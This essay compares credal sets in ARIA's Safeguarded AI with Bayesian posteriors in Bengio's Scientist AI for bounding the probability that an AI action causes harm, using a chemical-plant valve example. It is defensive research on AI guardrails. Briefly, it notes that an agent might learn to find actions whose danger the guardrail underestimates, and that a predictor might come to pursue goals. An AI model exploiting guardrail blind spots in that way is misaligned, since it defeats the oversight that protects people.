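# Credal sets in Safeguarded AI and Bayesian posteriors in scientist AI: two ways to bound the probability of harm

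## Two ways to represent what is not known

Credal sets and Bayesian posteriors are two ways to represent uncertainty about how the world works. AI safety researchers use both to estimate the probability that an action proposed by an AI system will cause harm. A guardrail then rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A Bayesian posterior assigns weights to competing hypotheses, and its user can average over them to get one harm probability. A credal set is a collection of probability distributions without weights, and its user takes the highest harm probability that any of them gives. For the same action, the two numbers can differ so much that a guardrail would reject it under one and allow it under the other.

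Each representation has a research programme behind it. ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds Safeguarded AI, which it first described as an effort to build a "gatekeeper" for other AI agents out of scientific world models and mathematical proofs. The programme has since turned towards tools for mathematical modelling and verification, but in the current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann still wants a modelling framework that can represent both Bayesian probabilities and uncertainty that no single probability expresses. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that computes the probability of various harms from an agent's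 proposed action.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

A world model is a mathematical description of how an environment behaves, which people use to predict the consequences of an action. For example, a model of a power grid can take a switching order and return the chance of a blackout. A theory is a hypothesis about the world that is precise enough to assign probabilities to observations and to harm. A world model may contain one theory or many.

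Suppose an AI agent in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Under theory A the pressure gauge works, under theory B it reads somewhat low, and under theory C it is stuck. Each theory assigns its own probabilities to the readings in the plant's log and to the event that opening the valve releases gas. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a theory as a probability distribution over observations, and harm as a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the theory, the action and the circumstances.

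A Bayesian starts by giving every theory a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a physical world model, *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests a strong prior probability for the known laws of physics and geometry. The gauge offers no such guide, so let each of its three theories have a prior weight of 1/3. Bayes' rule then turns priors into posteriors, the probabilities of the theories after the data have come in:

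posterior weight of a theory = prior weight × probability of the data under that theory ÷ a constant that makes the posterior weights add up to 1.

If the logged readings are 45 times as probable under A as under C, and 4 times as probable under B as under C, the posterior weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 45:4:1, or 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

The posterior predictive averages an event's probability over all theories, weighting each theory by its posterior probability. Suppose a coin is either fair, with posterior weight 0.8, or two-headed, with posterior weight 0.2. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. This is the right probability for someone who accepts the weights to use when betting on the next toss, but it is not the coin's true chance of heads, which is either 0.5 or 1.

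Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a committee of wise people to illustrate why averaging over theories can be unsafe. Every member's theory fits the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm predictions is an equal-weight vote, which goes wrong if the correct member is in a minority. To be sure of not underestimating the harm, one would have to use the highest prediction. Real theories are rarely all equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to adjust this worst case. Scientist AI's cautious guardrail therefore takes the maximum predicted harm over a plausible set of theories, those with high enough posterior weight.

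### Credal sets and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, from "unmeasurable uncertainty", which they cannot. Uncertainty that no single probability expresses is usually called Knightian uncertainty. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives a concrete example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random.

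The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black could be any number λ from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is the remainder, 2/3 − λ. Ellsberg represents what a person knows about the urn by the whole family of distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ). This family is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, none of which its user considers more likely than another. Closed means that the set includes its limits, here the urn with no black balls and the urn with no yellow ones. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. Only 61 urns are possible, with 0 to 60 black balls, and the mixtures fill the gaps between them. The mixtures belong in the set because a person who cannot rule out either of two urns can hardly rule out that someone tossed a coin to choose between them.

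The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the lower probability is the lowest. Ellsberg offered people four bets on the urn, each paying $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Lower probability of winning | Upper probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
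| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many of the people he asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No single distribution can account for both choices if the chooser only wants the better chance of winning, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. Ranking the bets by their lower probability reproduces the pattern, since 1/3 is greater than 0 and 2/3 is greater than 1/3. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some later experiments found such preferences to be rarer than researchers had supposed. The urn is still useful as a definition, which doesn't depend on what people choose.

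Assuming the worst distribution is less pessimistic than assuming the worst outcome. All four bets can pay nothing, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among them, as Ellsberg pointed out. The lower probability uses the worst distribution but still takes into account how likely the bad outcome is under it. A guardrail that considered only the worst conceivable outcome would reject nearly everything, because almost any action could end badly, whereas an upper probability of harm can be small.

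The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. In the urn, the upper probability of black is 2/3 because the lower probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3. An upper probability of harm of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a lower probability of safety of 0.95.

The width of the interval between the lower and upper probabilities carries information that a single number leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. With credal sets, heads gets the single value 0.5 for the fair coin and the interval from 0 to 1 for the coin of unknown bias.

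### Validity, tightness and realizability

A harm bound is a number claimed to be at least as large as the true probability of harm. It is valid if the claim holds, either always or with a stated frequency, and it is tighter the closer it is to the true probability. Let drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn stand for harm. A bound of 2/3 is valid whatever the urn contains, but if only 10 of the 90 balls are black, the true probability is 1/9 and the bound is six times too high. A bound of 1/2 would be tighter, but it is invalid if more than 45 balls are black. A bound of 1 is always valid but useless, because a guardrail that relied on it would reject every action. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

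Realizability is the assumption that the true world is one of the theories considered and has nonzero prior weight. In the plant, it fails if the gauge works perfectly but is connected to the wrong tank. Bayes' rule can only redistribute weight among the theories on the list, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero however much evidence favours it. Credal sets need a weaker assumption of the same kind. The true distribution must lie somewhere in the set, but it doesn't need a weight of its own. A set with the wrong boundaries can still exclude the truth. If one of the 30 red balls in Ellsberg's urn is really black, the chance of black can reach 61/90, just above the supposed maximum of 2/3.

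### One action, two verdicts

Suppose the three theories about the gauge give the following probabilities that opening the valve causes harm, and the guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.10.

| Theory | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Posterior weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gauge works) | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
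| B (gauge reads low) | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C (gauge has stuck) | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The products in the last column add up to 0.0169, the posterior predictive probability of harm. A guardrail that uses this probability allows the action, but one that uses the upper probability over all three theories, 0.60, rejects it.

Theory C has 2 per cent of the posterior but supplies about 71 per cent of the averaged risk. Its weight would have to rise to about 16 per cent, with A and B keeping their relative proportions, before the average crossed the threshold. With the prior weights, the average would have been 0.217 and the guardrail would have rejected the valve. The logged readings lowered the average to 0.0169.

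The readings leave the upper probability at 0.60. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard rule for updating a credal set conditions each member on the evidence separately and drops only those that gave the evidence probability zero. The readings were improbable under C but possible, so C stays in the set, and it counts as much as before because no member is treated as more likely than another. Anyone who wants the set to shrink as evidence accumulates, as Ellsberg expected the set of "reasonable" distributions to do, needs a further rule for discarding members.

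A plausible set is such a rule, and here the guardrail's decision depends on which theories the set keeps. If it keeps A, B and C, the worst case is 0.60 and the guardrail rejects. If it keeps A and B, the worst case is 0.05 and the guardrail allows. If it keeps only A, the worst case is 0.001, well below the average over all three theories. The worst case is therefore more cautious than the average only if the set includes enough theories.

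### Why mixtures do not raise the worst case

Three separate theories do not form a credal set, because a credal set must be convex. Their convex hull, the set of all mixtures of the three, is a credal set. Although the hull has infinitely many members, its upper probability is no higher than that of the three theories alone, and no harder to find.

Let the theories give the event harm probabilities h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let M be the largest of these. A mixture has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The mixture gives harm the probability

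w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ ≤ w₁M + w₂M + w₃M = M.

So no mixture gives a probability of harm above M. The hull also contains the theory that gives M, as the mixture with all its weight on that theory. The maximum over the hull therefore equals the maximum over the original theories, here 0.60, and the same argument works for any finite number of theories. To compute the upper probability of harm, a program only has to check the three theories, not the infinitely many mixtures.

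The posterior predictive is one of these mixtures, with weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. An average over a set of theories can therefore never exceed the upper probability over the same set. The upper probability, 0.60, is the highest average that any choice of weights can give, so a Bayesian can read it as the average under the most pessimistic possible posterior on these theories.

The hull contains worlds that none of the original theories describes. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be adapted to two safety devices. Under one theory, the devices fail independently, each with probability 1/3; under another, they fail independently, each with probability 2/3. In an equal mixture, each device fails with probability 1/2, but both fail together with probability 5/18, more than the 1/4 that independence would give, so mixing has made the failures correlated. The upper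 probability that both fail is still 4/9, from the more pessimistic theory. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that distinct sets can produce the same upper and lower probabilities, so these bounds do not identify the set they came from.

### Which number deserves trust

If A is the true theory, 0.0169 and 0.60 are both valid upper bounds on the probability of harm from opening the valve, but 0.60 is 600 times the true probability. If B is true, 0.0169 is too low, at about a third of the true probability, while 0.60 is well above it. If C is true, 0.60 is exact and 0.0169 is too low by a factor of about 35. The posterior predictive, 0.0169, is therefore a valid bound only under A, which has 90 per cent of the posterior weight.

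If the posterior weights are accurate, the average gives the correct rate of harm: among 10,000 proposed actions with these same numbers, about 169 will cause harm. An operator who can absorb such losses may reasonably want that figure, but one for whom a single release of gas is a disaster will care more that about 200 of the 10,000 carry a 60 per cent chance of it, and that the average does not show which ones.

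Accurate weights are a strong assumption, but in this example the weights can be somewhat inaccurate without changing the verdict. With a prior weight of 0.80 on C and 0.10 on each of the others, the same readings give a posterior predictive of 0.089, and the guardrail still allows the action. With 0.90 on C and 0.05 on each of the others, the posterior predictive is 0.165, and the guardrail rejects the action. The evidence against C is strong enough to outweigh a fairly high prior weight on C, but the upper probability does not use that evidence.

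The upper probability requires no weights, and it is a valid bound as long as the true harm probability is no greater than 0.60, even if the true theory is not on the list. If the gauge is connected to the wrong tank and the true figure is 0.80, both numbers are too low. Widening the credal set to cover every such possibility pushes the bound towards 1 and stops the plant. A guardrail's designer therefore has to decide which assumption is easier to defend: that the weights on the theories are good enough to act on, or that the set is wide enough to contain the truth and still narrow enough to allow safe actions.

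## What the two programmes commit to in writing

ARIA and the developers of Scientist AI have both changed their written plans since 2024, and neither programme exactly fits the contrast between credal sets and a single posterior. ARIA wanted sets of distributions from the start, but it also planned to train neural networks to approximate Bayesian posteriors, until it cancelled that work in 2025. Scientist AI has kept one posterior throughout, but in 2024 Bengio wanted its guardrail to use the worst harm estimate among the plausible theories. The guardrail he and his colleagues described in 2026 uses the posterior probability of harm instead.

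### Sets of models in ARIA's 2024 plan

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, published the original programme thesis in February 2024 and later revised it as *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design* (Dalrymple, 2024). His gatekeeper has three AI components. The first helps people write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. The second searches for a proof that a controller, such as an AI system that balances a power grid, keeps the probability of harm below a limit. The third trains the controller to make such proofs easier to find. A small trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

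Dalrymple wants the world model to cover Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". Here, a monad is a mathematical construction that specifies what kind of uncertain result a process can return and how to chain such processes. If each step of a chemical process returns a credal set over the plant's next state, the monad specifies how to combine these sets into one for the whole run.

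In an appendix on "epistemic conservatism", he argues for including Knightian uncertainty because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability distribution, or even a natural idea of "uniform" from which to build one. Ellsberg's urn, for example, contains 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Two people who both believe they are assuming nothing can give very different probabilities that ten or fewer are black. Someone who treats every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely gives 11/61, or about 0.18. Someone who treats each ball as equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of the others, gives less than one in ten million.

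In the same appendix, Dalrymple refers to two groups that had independently found nearly the same structure for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the computer scientists Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli. The second is Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, a learning theory whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. Both groups use convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall represents a process that never finishes. The appendix is an early list of research questions, one of which is whether the two versions can be unified. Dalrymple was inviting people to study infra-Bayesianism and had not yet adopted it.

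ARIA turned these questions into a funding call in April 2024, *Safeguarded AI: TA1.1 Theory*, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. ARIA asked for world models that define classes of probabilistic models, and it defined correctness to mean that the probability of harm from deployment stays within a limit that society accepts under every model in the class. If the class consists of the three theories about the pressure gauge, the stuck-gauge theory gives a harm probability of 0.60, so opening the valve fails the requirement if the limit is below 0.60.

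The call describes credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism, meaning possibilities that have no assigned probabilities. ARIA also allowed alternatives, including methods that work with lower probabilities directly, but warned that it was unlikely to fund approaches that fit poorly with probabilistic modelling. It also wanted the language to express Bayesian networks and large language models, each of which defines a single distribution. A single distribution is a credal set with one member, so a language built for sets can also express a posterior predictive. If the modellers write down only one distribution, the requirement to check every model in the class reduces to an ordinary Bayesian check. The protection therefore depends on how wide a class they choose, which the call does not prescribe.

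### Learned posteriors in the same plan

At the time of the theory call, ARIA expected its machine-learning area to train AI systems that write world models, guide the search for proofs and produce controllers that a proof can certify. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple added the objective of developing AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with respect to a world model. He had concluded that the programme should also explore estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that developers used adversarial training to look for cases where the estimates fail.

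Three of the four machine-learning objectives in the revised thesis include learned posteriors. Objective TA2(a), on world modelling, includes systems that learn to approximate posteriors from measurements and systems that propose a distribution over mathematical models from data alone. Dalrymple's examples include work Bengio co-authored on GFlowNets, which are neural networks that learn to sample objects, such as theories, in proportion to a given weight. Objective TA2(b), on coherent reasoning, includes amortised inference, which trains a network to output approximate posterior quantities in one fast pass. Objective TA2(c), on checking that an action is safe, also includes amortised inference.

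The two programmes share some of this thinking because Dalrymple and Bengio co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which derives a safety guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper allows the world model to be a probability distribution over hypotheses, such as a Bayesian posterior. It also ranks verification methods by the strength of their guarantees, and Dalrymple uses the upper part of that ranking to define his objectives.

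| Level | Method in the 2024 thesis | What the method offers |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | Amortised inference, or a neural network that guides an exact search | Answers that cohere with the world model |
| V7 | The same, plus an adversarial search for the worst values of unknowns that have no probabilities | Estimates that are correct in the limit of unlimited computation |
| V8 | Amortised inference with proven limits on its error | Estimates with a known accuracy after a finite computation |
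| V9 | An upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, with a proof certificate | A bound that holds whenever the world model does |

Level V7 in Dalrymple's thesis already combined the two representations. A network averages over the unknowns that have probabilities, and a search takes the worst case over those that don't. Dalrymple gave no rule for deciding which unknowns belong in which group.

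In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning area, *Safeguarded AI: TA2 Phase 1*, with a single award of £18 million to follow. Under the safety objective, a system would estimate a bound on the probability that an action violates the specification and reject the action if the bound exceeded a threshold. The guardrail that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2024 would reject actions in the same way. Developers could obtain the bound from proof certificates or from amortised inference whose guarantees improve with computing power. ARIA stated that it did not yet know which approaches would work best, so applicants could use learned posteriors but did not have to.

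### What the cancellation removed

ARIA never made the £18 million award and stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect not to select any team, because frontier models were improving faster than he had foreseen and he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default".

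Dalrymple's evidence was four or five models in a row that had exceeded his expectations, together with measurements on software work by METR, a nonprofit that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. These measurements support the expectation that general-purpose models will write formal models and search for proofs, and a proof checker will catch their mistakes. They provide much less evidence about whether a model's probabilities for competing theories are accurate. No such checker exists for posterior weights, so the argument for cancelling is weaker for learned posteriors than for proof search.

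ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling, according to the current thesis by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. Tooling now covers the modelling language, the infrastructure for storing and checking proofs, and the interfaces through which people audit them. TA2, which used to mean machine learning, now refers to applications. Ammann's second reason for the change of plan is that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

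The modelling language is still meant to represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It could store a posterior, but the programme no longer aims to train networks to compute one, so somebody else would have to supply it. Machine learning still has a role in the search for certificates. Ammann wants the infrastructure to support neural certificates, which are functions that a network learns and whose existence implies that a system has some desired property. Finding one can be hard, but checking it is much easier. Such certificates belong with the proofs at level V9, and the methods at V6 to V8 that relied on amortised inference have lost their dedicated funding.

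Credal sets are not an immediate priority. Ammann describes the programme's models as progressing from deterministic to probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic", and the first applications are in cybersecurity, where the aim is to prove properties of programs. ARIA has marked seven of its 22 listed theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety, without giving a reason. The first round of theory funding ran until September 2025, so "closed" may mean only that a grant ended.

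### From the most cautious theory to the posterior itself

Bengio explained the early guardrail in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the 2024 paper he wrote with Cohen and others. The guardrail takes its harm estimate from the most cautious theory in the plausible set. The proofs require a prior broad enough to include the truth.

Taking the maximum over plausible theories brings Bengio's guardrail close to a credal set, because a theory that barely qualifies as plausible can determine the answer. In ARIA's theory call, modellers choose and audit the class of models, whereas in the guardrail the prior, the data and a plausibility cutoff determine it.

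Bengio listed problems that he and his co-authors had not solved. The guardrail might greatly overestimate harm, and it has to run an optimisation for every action the agent proposes. Complete theories may be too large to handle, so he suggested working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. A neural network that approximates the posterior will make errors, and the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. For the computational problems, he proposed amortised inference, which ARIA had also included in objectives TA2(b) and TA2(c).

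In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues kept the Bayesian posterior over theories and gave much of their attention to a different danger, that the predictor itself might start to pursue goals. Their remedies include training it on an objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world and restricting it to questions about counterfactual situations. They also foresaw using the system both as a guardrail and as a research tool for building more capable AI safely.

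LawZero, a nonprofit that has Bengio as its scientific director, now develops Scientist AI. Its most detailed statement is a safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system's core is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement in natural language and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is one Bayesian posterior, written

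Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset with n examples. Before training, the developers would convert each source into a form that separates facts from claims. A verified measurement enters as a fact, but a newspaper article enters only as a record that somebody wrote certain words. Whether those words are true is then a question for the posterior. Bengio and colleagues specify this conversion as a list of requirements and do not provide a finished algorithm.

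The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can call on a second component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden facts that might bear on the question. The Predictor then averages its answers over a sample of these facts to approximate the posterior predictive. For the valve, this average would be near 0.0169, whereas the 2024 method would have returned 0.60 if the stuck gauge counted as plausible and 0.05 if it did not. The 2026 argument also provides for conservative margins to absorb approximation errors and for abstention when uncertainty is large. A margin for the network's error corrects for the Predictor's distance from the posterior, but not for the possibility that the average over theories is itself far below the true probability of harm, which the 2024 maximum was meant to address.

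### Harm compared with doing nothing

The 2026 guardrail applies its threshold α to the difference in log-odds of harm between acting and abstaining, rather than to the probability of harm itself. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than α, the system withholds its output. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, the odds of harm would be about 42 times as high with the answer, a difference of about 3.7 in log-odds.

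Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to proportional increases in small risks. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent adds only about 0.4. With α set to 1, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. A designer who cares about the absolute increase would need another rule.

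ARIA also measures harm against inaction, but in another way. In an example specification, Dalrymple limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and all the unknowns had resolved in the same way. Suppose doing nothing would cause harm in half of the possible cases and acting would cause harm in the other half. The two probabilities of harm are equal, so the excess log-odds are zero and LawZero's guardrail allows the action, but Dalrymple's counterfactual probability is 0.5. The programmes could therefore reach different verdicts even if they used the same distribution over the world.

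### What the 2026 theorem bounds

The central theorem in the 2026 safety argument concerns the outcome of training. Training a neural network involves chance, so it could produce any of a great many Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They group Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. The theorem then states that, at any step of training,

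probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training has favoured some Predictors over others. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.001.

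The theorem does contain a worst case, since R_shell is a maximum, but the maximum is over loss bands and no longer over theories about the world. A small value of C_bad × R_shell means that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors combine to let a harmful plan through. The theorem does not give a harm bound for any particular action.

The inequality is only as useful as the case for both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which are rare among randomly chosen Predictors. They also argue that training does not steer the network toward such patterns, because it gives no reward for the consequences of the network's answers. Both arguments are plausible, but each needs testing on real networks. LawZero acknowledged in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper,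 that the result rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee", and it proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior Pₙ, not by the true distribution of events. More computing power can bring the Predictor closer to Pₙ but cannot make Pₙ more accurate. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data, and they leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

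Suppose the gauge in the chemical plant is stuck. A Predictor that reproduces the posterior perfectly will estimate the probability of harm at 0.0169, when it is actually 0.60. If the guardrail's threshold is loose enough for 0.0169 to pass, the valve opens, and the Predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem. ARIA's 2024 criterion would have kept the valve shut if the modellers had included the possibility of a stuck gauge.

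## Philosophical arguments for sharp and for imprecise probabilities

The estimate of 0.0169 for the valve depends on the prior weights, and each theory got 1/3 only because there was no reason to weight them differently. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence in such cases always supports a single probability. They call a degree of belief a credence, which is sharp if it is one number and imprecise if it is a set or an interval of numbers. Their dispute is mostly about what a perfectly rational believer would think, so whether an argument succeeds there does not determine whether it matters for a harm bound.

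### Sparse and unspecific evidence

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) defends sharp credences but begins with a good example for imprecise ones. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker has no statistics on such people and no symmetry to exploit when judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Any exact figure, such as 54 or 18 per cent, looks arbitrary, and an interval such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest. Scarce evidence alone does not make exact figures look arbitrary. Hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50 per cent is clearly the right credence.

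Several philosophers and statisticians hold that evidence this sparse does not justify an exact probability. In passages that Elga quotes, Isaac Levi (1985) describes an exact judgement on insufficient evidence as "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Peter Walley (1991) calls lack of information the most important source of imprecision. James Joyce (2005) holds that the right response to unspecific evidence is the whole family of credence functions that the evidence does not exclude. These arguments do not depend on the limits of brains or computers, because an onlooker with unlimited computing power would still have only two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish as evidence.

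Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Balance is how far the evidence favours one side, and weight is how much relevant evidence there is. A Bayesian's probability of heads does not show the weight. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability is 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for one that nobody has tossed.

Defenders of sharp credences reply that the two credences differ in how much they change with new evidence, which Brian Skyrms calls their resiliency. If each coin now lands heads once more, the Bayesian's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 2/3 for the untested coin, but only to 52/103, or about 0.505, for the tested one. A single distribution over biases therefore records the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resiliency cannot justify preferring a bet on the tested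 coin, because both bets have the same expected value. A guardrail that uses the posterior predictive likewise treats a harm probability of 0.05 based on thousands of trials exactly like one based on a guess, even though the guess is much more likely to be far from the truth.

The width of an interval is not a reliable measure of the weight of evidence either. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the interval is wide because the evidence conflicts, and more evidence of the same kind would not narrow it. For a harm bound, the cause of the width matters less than the upper end, which comes from the witness who gives the higher probability of harm.

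The case for imprecision is clearest when the evidence fixes some probabilities and not others. If two events have probabilities p and q and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both happen can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q).

Suppose each of two safety valves fails with probability 0.1. Both fail with probability 0.01 if the failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always happen together. Someone who knows only the two failure rates cannot justify an upper bound below 0.1 on the probability that both fail. Choosing 0.01 assumes independence without evidence and could make the estimate ten times too low.

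Two people who both assume nothing about a quantity can give it different probabilities, as with the balls in Ellsberg's urn. The philosopher Jake Chandler (2014) argues this with a variable and its reciprocal. In climate science, for example, the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose the time is between one and two hours. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 90 minutes is 1/2. If every fall rate in the corresponding range is equally likely, the chance is 1/3. The philosopher Jon Williamson answers that the choice of description encodes some of our evidence. Sometimes it does, since engineers may have good reasons to describe a system in one way. When they have none, a set that contains both distributions commits them to less than choosing one would. The set's upper probability is 1/2, the higher of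 the two chances.

Some philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities reject the requirement that the set of probabilities be convex. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine a coin found near a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. They suggest that the credence in heads should be the pair {1/4, 3/4}, which leaves out 1/2 because the factory makes no fair coins. The disagreement doesn't affect a harm bound, because adding mixtures of the probabilities in a set never raises the highest probability of harm.

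### Updating every member of the set

The rule from the valve example, which updates every member of a credal set separately, is called the generalised Bayes rule. If P is the set, H the event of interest and E the new evidence, then

P(H | E) = { p(H | E) : p in P and p(E) > 0 }.

The new upper probability is the highest value in this collection. The rule keeps every member that gave the evidence a nonzero probability, so some sets give the same range of probabilities however much evidence arrives. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

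Suppose a dangerous theory and a safe theory are the only two possibilities. One member of the set gives the dangerous theory prior weight q. Let the evidence have probability a under the dangerous theory and b under the safe one, neither of them zero. The posterior weight of the dangerous theory is then

aq ÷ (aq + b(1 − q)).

The formula gives 0 at q = 0 and 1 at q = 1, whatever a and b are, and the result changes continuously with q in between. A set that contains every prior from 0 to 1 therefore still contains every value from 0 to 1 after updating, however strong the evidence. For the same reason, the logged readings could not lower the upper probability of 0.60 for the valve.

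Walley accepted that a completely ignorant prior leads to a completely ignorant posterior, and thought this result appropriate given such an extreme starting point. He recommended priors that are close to ignorant, because evidence can change them. The table shows how much the last step to certainty matters when each observation is twice as probable under the safe theory as under the dangerous one.

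| Highest prior weight on the dangerous theory | Highest posterior weight after 10 observations | Highest posterior weight after 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.088 | 0.00009 |
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.00095 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Susanna Rinard (2013) goes further than Walley and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. A guardrail's designer needs only the weaker claim that the prior weight of the dangerous theories has a ceiling below 1, because only the upper end of the range matters. Suppose the set allows the stuck-gauge theory any prior weight from 0 to 0.80 and divides the rest equally between the other two theories. After the readings, the upper probability of harm from opening the valve is 0.089, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 allows the action. The designer must defend the ceiling of 0.80, but that is easier than defending a weight of exactly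 1/3.

Belief inertia makes a harm bound loose but not invalid, and the ceiling tightens the bound but requires an assumption. Another remedy is to discard members of the credal set by a rule, such as the one that defines the plausible set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a rule that would drop members that gave the evidence a very small probability, but notes that the details still need working out.

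### When learning widens the interval

A set can also become less informative when evidence arrives. The philosopher Roger White made this objection in 2010 with a coin game. He picks a claim X about which the player knows nothing. He writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that the player cannot tell which side is which, and tosses the coin. It lands with "X" facing up.

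Before the toss, the player's credence in heads was 0.5. Take a member of the player's set that gives X probability x. "X" can face up in two ways: X is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability x/2, or X is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given that "X" faces up is

(x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x.

Since the player knows nothing about X, x ranges from 0 to 1, and so does the new credence in heads. If "not X" had landed face up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening of the credence "dilation".

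White finds it absurd that the player's credence will change from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1 whichever side faces up. He appeals to the reflection principle, which requires a person's present credence to match the credence they expect to have later. If the player already knows that the later credence will be the whole interval, a present credence of 0.5 seems mistaken.

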